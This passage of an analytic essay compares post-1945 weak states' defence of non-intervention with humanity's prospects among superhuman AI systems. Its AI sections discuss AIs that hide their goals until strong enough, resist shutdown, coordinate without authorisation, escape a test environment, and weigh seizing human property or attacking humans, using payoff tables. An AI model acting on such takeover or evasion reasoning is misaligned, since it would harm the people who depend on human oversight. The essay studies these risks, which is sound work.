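In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, small states had an equal vote in the Assembly but no common bloc. Under Article 10 of the League's Covenant, members promised to respect one another's territorial integrity and independence and to preserve them against aggression. On paper, this went further than the UN Charter, since it obliged members to defend each other.

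Colonial rule was still considered legitimate. In 1935 only three African countries belonged to the League of Nations, and a white minority governed one of them, South Africa. Tocqueville 21's *The Rise and Fall of Self-Determination* (2022), a review of Getachew's book, notes that people had been working out how they might become independent since around the First World War, but they had no governments to cast votes for them. Krasner's *Pervasive Not Perverse* (1997) points out that India had a seat while Britain ruled it. The victors of the First World War also pressed Albania, the Baltic states and later Iraq to promise rights to their minorities as a condition of joining, although Britain and France made no such promise about their own minorities.

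In September 1931 Japan began occupying Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Small European states such as Czechoslovakia and Sweden pushed for a firm response. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945. So a lopsided vote that had no effect on the invader did not require a bloc of former colonies.

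Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 got a stronger response than most Cold War invasions. About fifty governments agreed to economic sanctions, but these left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. That December the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia, and abandoned the plan only after a newspaper published it. Italy annexed the country in May 1936, and in July the League's Assembly voted to end the sanctions. By the end of 1938 Britain, France and most other governments had recognised the conquest.

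Racial hierarchy made this easier. The League had required Ethiopia to make promises about slavery when it joined in 1923, and Italy later used slavery there to argue that the country did not deserve membership. Getachew's *Introduction. Worldmaking after Empire* lists a chapter on how the League preserved that hierarchy. After 1960, such an argument would have faced a majority of states that had suffered from it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, no government proposed letting Iraq keep it on the grounds that Kuwait was badly governed.

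Ethiopia's conquest also shows that recognition alone is weak protection. The country was a League member with its own diplomats, and Italy took it anyway. After 1945, other governments usually went on treating an annexed state as a state. The League's members had begun to do this for Ethiopia, but they did not keep it up for long. In September 1936 the League's Assembly let the Ethiopian delegation keep its seat, although Britain and France wanted to bring Italy back to the League.

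The comparison cannot show how much the bloc contributed, because too much else was different. The United States never joined the League, nuclear weapons did not exist, and three of the strongest states wanted more territory. A majority of newly independent states would not have stopped Germany in 1939, but it might have made it much harder for governments to recognize Italy's conquest.

The Americas between the wars offer a second comparison. The Latin American republics had no nuclear weapons to fear and no rival superpower to turn to, and they faced one dominant neighbour. Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas* describes how these states tried to end US interventions by creating international norms against them. They outnumbered the United States twenty to one at regional conferences. The United States resisted their non-intervention proposal at Havana in 1928 but accepted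 it in the 1930s. It withdrew its Marines from Nicaragua in 1933 and from Haiti in 1934, and did not openly land troops to decide a Latin American country's government again until 1965.

This is the best evidence that weak states can win some restraint by numbers and argument alone. It is not conclusive, because the occupations had become expensive and unpopular at home during the Depression, and President Franklin Roosevelt wanted better trade relations with the region. The restraint lasted only until the US government saw a communist threat in Guatemala and turned to covert action.

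### How much credit the bloc deserves

The timing makes it nearly certain that the bloc did not start the decline in conquest. The economic defeat shows just as clearly that a majority could not impose rules on strong states that rejected them. Any explanation that relies on the bloc alone is therefore wrong.

There is good evidence that the bloc made non-intervention a universal rule and ended the exception for colonies. The Latin American treaties covered only one region, and the Covenant and the Charter left empires in place. Without African and Asian votes, the Assembly would probably not have adopted resolution 1514 in 1960, or called so persistently for independence in places such as Namibia and East Timor. Most large colonies would still have become independent, because Britain and France could no longer afford to hold them, but smaller colonies and those that sought independence later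 would have had less support. The judges in the Chagos case would have lacked resolution 1514, the text they relied on most.

It is likely, but less certain, that the bloc made open intervention more politically damaging, mainly while the superpowers were competing for its approval. The effort officials put into secrecy and legal excuses supports this, although they usually intervened anyway. Krasner's explanation fits their conduct best, but it depends on leaders having an audience that expects them to affirm the rule. The bloc was a large part of that audience for much of the period after 1960.

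The evidence is weakest on how many interventions the rule prevented. Abandoned plans don't produce coups that historians can count, and governments often drop plans for several reasons at once. Historians would need documents in which officials rejected an intervention because of how the General Assembly or the non-aligned states would react. A few documents show officials considering those reactions when deciding whether to act openly or secretly, as in the Bay of Pigs landing, but the officials chose a less visible method rather than deciding not to intervene.

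## Would AI systems have reasons to keep a norm that protects humans?

African governments respected their small neighbours' borders partly because they feared for their own. If AI systems ever became stronger than humans, people might have to depend on those systems having a similar motive.

Suppose many AI systems, built by different companies, do nearly all the world's work. They earn money and pursue goals of their own, some of which nobody intended. No single system could defeat the rest, but together they could easily defeat humanity. People no longer have skills that anyone would pay for, so they live on income from land and companies they already own, and they still elect their own governments. A retired teacher in Lyon, for example, owns a flat and some shares in a shipping firm that AIs run. The AIs could take both, and could also decide who governs Lyon.

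### The precedent argument

According to the precedent argument, powerful parties spare a weak one because violating its protections would weaken the rule that also protects them. The American economist Robin Hanson applied an early version to AI in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in another country. A retiree has little to offer employers there, and cares less about the neighbours' values than about whether they obey the law. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably if robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. A separate law for humans would protect them much less, because robots could change it without affecting one another.

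Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a fuller version, starting from the claim that no complex economy can work without secure property. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned food from peasants. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent as a result. Russia's civil war must account for part of the collapse, but few economists would dispute the general claim.

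The next premise is that taking everything from one group alarms everyone else. Assadi estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because people everywhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing.

That depends on where people expect the seizures to stop. Starting in 1947, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell about a third of the country's farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Japanese manufacturers kept investing, and the economy grew quickly for the next two decades. Factory owners could see that the reform was aimed at rented farmland and did not apply to factories, whereas the Bolsheviks had threatened nearly every owner.

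Assadi's argument also requires AIs to own property under the same law as humans, because an AI that is itself property has nothing to lose if property rights collapse. He would therefore let AIs earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own assets such as land and shares. He would limit these rights to systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, and told AXRP that the models then available did not qualify. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, which gives him a commercial interest in AI development.

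AIs could have reasons to keep a norm that protects humans even if they didn't like humans or need their work. Assadi argues that even an AI that only wanted paperclips, a stock example of an unintended goal, could invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would have to weigh that steady supply against a risky war.

### Why would a working AI worry about an idle human?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that AIs could exclude only those who produce nothing, so any AI with a job would feel safe. Assadi replied that working AIs would expect newer models to replace them, after which they would live on their savings, like the teacher in Lyon. Similarly, a forty-year-old has little to gain from a rule that lets the government take pensioners' savings, because they will eventually be a pensioner too.

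Some AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thought they would still depend on weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. Both agreed they had little evidence on how easy that would be.

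Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant, because that AI would have no one to fear. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AIs will improve their own software in a runaway process, which is how such dominance is usually expected to arise. On the podcast he put the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster at about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they do not. These are personal guesses, but they show that even a supporter of shared property thinks it would leave a serious risk.

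### Two per cent against forty

Suppose an AI could add 2 per cent to its wealth by seizing human property, but would lose 40 per cent if AIs then stopped respecting one another's property. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth would refrain if it put the chance of that loss above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 40 is 2.

The chance of collapse depends on whether other AIs see the seizure as a threat to themselves and whether their alarm then destroys trust among them. The figures below are illustrative.

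| | No clear line between AIs and humans | Clear line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that other AIs feel threatened | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that their alarm ends the rule | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of collapse | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss, as a share of wealth | 4% | 0.8% |
| Gain from seizing | 2% | 2% |
| What the AI does | Refrains | Seizes |

The AI's goals and the value of the property are the same in both columns. In the second column, the AI seizes the property because the other AIs believe it will take only from humans.

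This is a serious problem for Assadi's answer to Filan. A rule that "the useless lose their property" would threaten every AI that expects to become useless, but a rule that "humans lose their property" need not threaten any AI, because an AI cannot become human. Assadi replies that people can divide the world in countless ways and that few of these divisions lead to war. He sees no reason why future conflicts should set all AIs against all humans, when mixed groups could just as easily fight each other. He may be right about wars, but AIs that wanted to seize property without frightening one another would look for a rule that threatened none of them, and a rule that targets only humans is an obvious choice.

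Growth could help humans. If AIs became so rich that human property was worth only 0.2 per cent of an AI's wealth, a 0.5 per cent risk of collapse would be enough to deter it from taking that property. Even the clear line in the table would then protect the teacher's flat.

Assadi's argument needs several AIs so that they can fear one another, but each additional AI is also one more that might break the rule first. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. If a hundred AIs decided independently, there would be about a 39 per cent chance that at least one would seize something, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. If they did, humans would have an enforcer, which weak states seldom had when a strong state broke the rule against intervention.

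### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but they expect trade to keep the peace. They model all AIs as one player and all humans as another, which leaves out the AIs' fear of one another.

They begin with an AI whose goals differ from those of the company that owns it. The law allows the company to shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to strike first. The model gives each side these payoffs:

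| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

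Salib and Goldstein point out that a promise not to fight could not be enforced, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the complaint. The same would be true of a declaration of non-intervention between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small contracts, which courts can enforce. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges, trade has earned each side more than the 5,000 units it could get from a surprise attack.

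That calculation ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. If exchanges happen daily, that is a discount of about 20 per cent a year, and many investors are more patient than that. Hardly anyone would be patient enough if they happened only once a year. The problem would ease if trade became more valuable over time, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

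Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, either will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights for AIs partly as a way for humans to signal that they mean to cooperate. They also admit that an AI might use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. To prevent this, they would make its rights conditional on its not using its resources to increase its ability to harm humans.

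### What a peaceful deal could cost

Simon Goldstein's paper "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?" examines the causes of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually prefer a deal. They may fight anyway if they misjudge each other's strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep the deal once the balance of power changes. Goldstein considers both problems especially likely with AI, whose abilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly. Humans and AIs might also lack focal points, which are obvious places to stop, such as a river between two armies.

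In one example from the joint article, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each more than that. But if humans have only a 5 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 4 per cent from a war and the AIs 76 per cent. Both would still prefer peace, but the AIs could demand nearly everything in return for peace. China and Siam were in a similar position when they accepted unequal treaties.

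Trade protects humans only while they have something to sell, which they might even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its computers so that it could spend its computing time on something more valuable.

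This works if the AI is limited by computer chips, since people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is limited by energy, it competes with the people it might hire for the same power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the power and let humans starve.

Assadi's argument is meant to hold even then. He expects AIs to work alongside humans for a long period, because AIs will excel at some things and remain bad at others. During that time they would come to rely on human property law, and they would continue to do so after human labour had lost its value. Trade might therefore protect humans at first and precedent might protect them later, as long as precedent took hold before trade stopped protecting them.

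### Hens and ice cream sellers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. They reply to arguments like Assadi's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there would necessarily be several rival AIs, but think humans would not be safe even if there were.

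Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could take human property and remain honest with one another, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer robs his neighbours. They also expect AIs to have ways of building trust that humans could not use. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third that both trusted. In the worked example, the farmer comparison suggests that other AIs are less likely to feel threatened, and mind inspection makes their alarm less likely to end the rule.

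If Anyone Builds It also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the major decisions. It predicts that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end.

Assadi answers that the main reason people do not trade with animals is that animals cannot understand an offer. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, ants could clean pipes if anyone could explain the job to them. Humans do understand contracts, and a far more sophisticated party can still respect a less sophisticated one's property. Amazon, for example, does not take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand how the company is organised.

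The ice cream seller is a weak example, because he is protected by police and courts that are stronger than Amazon. AIs that dominated the world would probably control the police and courts too. Assadi is more convincing on mind inspection. Present AIs are neural networks, which even their makers find hard to interpret, and an AI that helped to build a joint enforcer could hide a weakness in it. But AIs would not have to trust one another completely, only to believe that the seizures would stop at humans.

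On the AXRP podcast, Filan raised the harder case of animals. If the precedent argument worked, people might spare pigs in the hope that future AIs would spare people, but hardly anyone does. Assadi replied that most people have never considered the idea, and that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return. AIs, however, would know that more capable AIs were coming.

### When the outsiders were people

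Colonised peoples, whom Yudkowsky and Soares mention in only one sentence, are a harder test for Assadi's argument than dodos or hens. They could talk, trade and sign treaties, yet Europeans excluded them under the standard of civilisation. Britain's annexation of the Punjab in 1849 gave landowners in France no reason to worry about their own titles to land.

The Cherokees had gone a long way towards joining the American system. They farmed, adopted a written constitution in 1827, and took their case to American courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white citizens by lottery anyway, and federal troops expelled most of the Cherokees in 1838. Assadi considers this a mistake, because it made it harder for other tribes to trust American promises and worsened later wars. But the harm arose in dealings with other outsiders,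 while white Americans kept buying and selling land with confidence, including the land Georgia had just given away.

He also argues that conquerors seldom take everything, and notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Those princes kept much of their property but lost much of their self-rule, since Britain controlled their foreign relations and could depose them. Assadi accepts that taking part of a people's property can be profitable. He told AXRP that President Thomas Jefferson's plan to pressure the tribes into giving up most of their land in return for ploughs and training was economically rational, though Assadi did not call it just.

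Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which dispossessing a people completely was profitable. He attributes this partly to the lack of a shared legal system and of any Tasmanian authority the colonists could negotiate with. But George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, did negotiate with Aboriginal leaders in 1831, and the colony still exiled their people to Flinders Island afterwards.

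Slave-owning societies present the same difficulty, because they kept property very secure for one group while denying rights to another. Roman law protected contracts and inheritance among citizens for centuries while Romans bought and sold people. Planters in the American South borrowed money against the people they enslaved. In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and that Congress could not deprive slaveholders of their human property by banning slavery in the western territories.

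Assadi draws a different lesson from slavery. Enslaved people have sometimes massacred free ones, as in Haiti in 1804, and he fears that AIs without rights would have a similar reason to unite against humans. This argument gives humans a reason to include AIs, but it gives AIs no reason to include humans who are too weak to revolt.

Abraham Lincoln used the precedent argument against slavery in a private note, usually dated to 1854. He reasoned that if lighter skin gave a man the right to enslave others, then anyone with even lighter skin could enslave him, and if intelligence gave him that right, then anyone more intelligent could enslave him. Slaveholders could ignore this argument because they needed only a division between white and Black that most white people trusted, and never intended to rank white people by shade or intellect.

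Free Black Americans had good reason to fear being enslaved. Kidnappers sold free Black Northerners into slavery, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave or face enslavement. The weakest AIs might be in a similarly insecure position, which would give them more reason than other AIs to defend human property. But they could also try to join the group whose rights are secure, even if others remain excluded. Japan, for example, ended its unequal treatment by Europeans in 1899 and annexed Korea in 1910.

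A division that seems secure can still fail eventually. In 1950 the Martinican writer Aimé Césaire argued that Nazi Germany had done to Europeans what Europeans had until then done only to colonised peoples. If he was right, the precedent did harm Europe, but decades too late to help the people Europe had colonised.

### What each side must show

Assadi has to show that AIs would not trust an exception to the norm to stay limited to humans. They would have more reason to doubt this if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, recorded them in the same registers and settled disputes in the same courts. Taking only the humans' shares would then mean changing institutions that the AIs' own savings depended on. Humans and AIs would have to keep sharing these institutions long after humans had stopped contributing anything, and the Cherokees' experience suggests that using the same courts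 is not enough by itself.

He would also need a separate argument about self-rule. AIs that respected every property title could still decide who governed Lyon, for example by controlling most of what its voters read. After 1945, strong states respected weak states' borders much more reliably than they stayed out of weak states' governments. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies often have secure property in countries where they cannot vote, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans with nothing to sell would not have that protection either.

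Yudkowsky and Soares have to show both that AIs could draw a line between themselves and humans and that AIs would believe it would stay there. A new AI might be further ahead of an old one than the old one was ahead of people, and Lincoln's warning about intelligence would then apply to AIs as well. Their critics can also ask whether mind inspection would work between rivals of very different ability, since the weaker one might not understand what it was shown.

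Humans could get some evidence before they were in danger by watching how newer AIs treated older ones that had savings but no work. Assadi's argument would look much stronger if the newer AIs left those savings alone. If they took the savings and the other AIs kept trading as before, humans could hardly expect better treatment.

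## Could humans act as a bloc among AI systems?

Assadi's argument relies on what AIs fear from one another. After 1945, weak states also acted for themselves by voting and bargaining together, and humans might try the same among AI systems. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between humanity and the Non-Aligned Movement, so any lesson humans draw from the movement is an inference.

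Five conditions helped weak states defend non-intervention. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each holds for humans now and would hold in the world of the teacher in Lyon, where AIs do nearly all the work.

| Condition | Weak states after 1945 | Humans today | If AIs do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum where the weak have votes | The General Assembly | Parliaments and the Assembly, but no AI takes part | Votes continue, but AIs may draft and apply the laws |
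| Powerful rivals who want their support | The United States and the Soviet Union | Companies want customers, and governments want allies | Only if rival AIs have some use for human approval |
| Something the strong need from them | Votes, bases and some raw materials | Chips, electricity, labour and money | Very little, unless humans still control the chips or the power |
| A demand that costs the strong little | Leaving borders and governments alone | Limits on AI, which cost companies profits | Cheap in money, but perhaps not in land |
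| The ability to stay together | About nine votes in ten with the group | Weak, because companies and countries are racing | Weaker still if AIs shape what people believe |

### A vote without the strong in the room

The United States voted for resolution 2131 in the UN General Assembly in 1965, and judges later examined what it had accepted and held it to that. AI systems have no seat in the Assembly or in any parliament, so a human declaration against AI intervention would record only what humans, the weaker side, wanted.

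If a company asked its model to endorse the declaration, the model might well agree, but this would be poor evidence of what a much stronger system would do, because companies train models to give answers that people approve of. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI with goals of its own would have reason to hide them and behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them.

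Human votes might also come to matter less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which politicians still formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would still be voting for politicians, but those politicians would have little control over the decisions.

Weak states could understand what was going on at least as well as strong ones. Tanzania's diplomats could read an American legal argument and find its flaws. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume this rough equality of minds. Citizens cannot contest an abuse of power that they cannot recognise. Rost tested an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers against six standards and found that it failed four. Better institutions might fix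 two of those failures. One of the other two concerns non-domination, the freedom from arbitrary power that Getachew placed at the centre of anti-colonial thought.

### What the Assembly has done about AI

The United States and China briefly competed for the Assembly's approval on AI, much as the superpowers had over intervention. In March 2024 the United States led the first resolution on the subject, which China and 122 other countries co-sponsored. That July the Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution on giving poorer countries equal access to AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

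In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. By February 2026, when members appointed the panel's 40 experts, the United States was objecting. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations. The other 72 members did not vote. The news agency AP (2026) quoted the secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technology. Such a panel would help the G77 delegate who could not argue about AI because he had no analysis to use.

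Military AI divided the members in a similar way. In 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to call for informal talks on the subject. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the resolution. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it now objected that the resolution could lead towards global governance. In another resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

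A majority of 167 is larger than the one for resolution 2131, but the United States and Russia are among the states that a rule on military AI would most need to restrain. The vote therefore looks more like the one on the economic charter of 1974. These resolutions also concern what governments do with AI, and none is meant to set a rule for AI systems that act on their own.

If AIs did most of the work, humans acting as a bloc would need rival AIs that wanted their support. AIs might want it if human courts still decided who owned the power stations, because each AI would then want the judges on its side. If AIs settled such questions among themselves, they would have no more reason to seek human support than Britain and France had for consulting African rulers in Berlin in 1884.

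### Why governments need their people

Most weak states had little that strong states needed, which weakened their economic bargaining more than it threatened their survival. Humans are in a far stronger position today, because AI companies cannot operate without people to make chips, run power stations and pay for the product.

Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains much of why governments treat their citizens tolerably. A government needs workers to tax, so it has a reason to educate them. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours, and officials, who can apply a harsh law gently. Elections matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect these practical needs may matter more.

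AI could remove each of them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national output for more than a century. If AIs did the work, that income would go to whoever owned them, and the government would tax AI profits instead of wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the government's need for loyal police, and if it could predict a protest, it could stop it before it began. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry and company replaced people with AI because it was cheaper and competitors were doing the same.

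The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Such a government can do without its citizens' taxes and buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families, so ordinary people have less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect. They add that paying everyone an income from those profits would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

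Norway is a partial exception. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained democratic, probably because it already had strong parties, courts and unions when companies found the oil. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them. But the example suggests that people keep more power if they secure it before the new income arrives.

### A deal between unequals

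Bengio and colleagues think humans and AIs could reach an agreement that benefits both while an AI is useful to people and can't yet overpower them. Once the AI could almost certainly win a conflict, it would have little reason to keep the agreement. Similarly, two countries with nuclear weapons can live in peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace might end if one found a way to strike without retaliation.

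They compare AI to an invasive species that eats the same food as a native one, because companies design AI systems to do the same things that people do. Such a species can survive without the native one, whereas a predator would starve if it wiped out its prey.

The history of weak states since 1945 counts against the strongest version of this argument. Bengio and colleagues write that great imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side, but most states have been far too weak to threaten the United States or the Soviet Union, and nearly all kept their borders. The Gambia, for example, survived even though it could not destroy Senegal, its larger neighbor.

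But it did not face Senegal alone. Other African governments wanted inherited borders to hold, and outside powers could have punished an annexation. Invading armies also had to govern people who could strike, hide weapons or refuse to pay taxes. AIs that did not need human workers would lose nothing from a strike. Humans might therefore survive the imbalance if another strong party had an interest in their independence, as Assadi hopes other AIs would.

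### How much would leaving humans alone cost?

Strong states accepted demands to refrain from something more readily than demands to pay. Humans could likewise ask AIs to stay out of human governments and leave people what they already have. If AIs used, for example, a hundred times as much energy as the whole world uses today, leaving people their present supply would mean forgoing an amount equal to about 1 per cent of the AIs' own.

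Land is different because its supply does not grow with the economy. Farms and pasture cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and AIs might want much of it for solar panels or data centres. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even basic goods became unaffordable. AIs could do this without taking anybody's property. A family that rented its home and bought its food would suffer long before the teacher in Lyon, who owns a flat.

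Human safety measures could also work against an AI's interests. People will want to keep the power to switch AI systems off, but Bengio and colleagues expect many AIs to resist this, since an AI cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off. The Non-Aligned Movement's rule against hosting great-power bases made its members less threatening to both superpowers. If humans tried to reassure AIs in a similar way by giving up the off switch, they would lose their best protection.

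### A persuader for every person

Members of a bloc have to agree on their demands and then turn down separate offers. Donors who wanted a government's vote usually had to offer aid or make threats, but an AI could try to persuade millions of people separately at very little cost.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

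| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still did better than they did.

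The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false claims.

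In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to break up a political movement. But many people talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody has measured what months of persuasion would do.

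The AIs in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, so the results do not show that AIs would try to divide humans on their own initiative. Persuasive AI could even help a bloc. A G77 mission with five diplomats could use it to analyse drafts and prepare arguments, work that only Cuba or Pakistan now has the staff to do. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying such systems could choose which positions the systems will argue for.

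AIs may also find it easy to organise themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found many AI agents coordinating without authorisation.

### Workers, lawmakers and the problem of one defector

People at rival AI companies have begun to act together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

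This was a modest request, because the signatories wanted the option of slowing down and did not call for an immediate halt. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explain that they turned to a government because each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the same term Salib and Goldstein use for humans and AIs.

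In a September letter, American state lawmakers also called on the companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). The public has been less active. Rost cites a statement against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. It has more than 133,000 signatures, about one for every 60,000 people in the world.

An earlier dispute shows how a customer can put pressure on such unity. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The two companies had much the same incentive as the Latin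 American debtors of 1984, each of which could get better terms by dealing with the creditors alone.

Slowing AI development also requires much more unity than passing a resolution. The G77 can lose a tenth of its members and still win an ordinary vote easily. But if ten companies agree to a pause, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it, there is only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. One company that carries on could build the system the others had agreed not to build, and its progress would give them a reason to start again. A human bloc would therefore need inspections and penalties, which neither NAM nor the G77 ever had.

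### People still build and own the systems

The largest difference between weak states and humans favours humans. Weak states had to deal with great powers that already existed, and they could not write the American constitution or decide what Soviet leaders would want. Humans still choose what to train AI systems to do, own the computers those systems run on and can refuse to build the next system.

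Bengio and colleagues would use this advantage to avoid creating a stronger party. They propose an AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to check whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous. A government or company could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers, so the plan also depends on laws and security.

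Human control of AI is already imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. The incident shows that AI systems can do things their owners did not authorise, but also that the owners could still stop the training.

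Ownership of AI systems is also very unequal. A farmer in Malawi has no more say over how an American company trains its models than Malawi had over American foreign policy. The first powerful party most people have to deal with will be a company or government that controls AI. If the owners later lost control, everyone else would share the consequences despite having had no say in the decisions.

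Delay may also hurt humans more than it hurt weak states. Between 1945 and 1970 weak states grew in number and gained votes, so they could come back to a question every few years. Humans may have the most influence now, and less with each task that AIs take over.

### Writing sovereignty into a model's instructions

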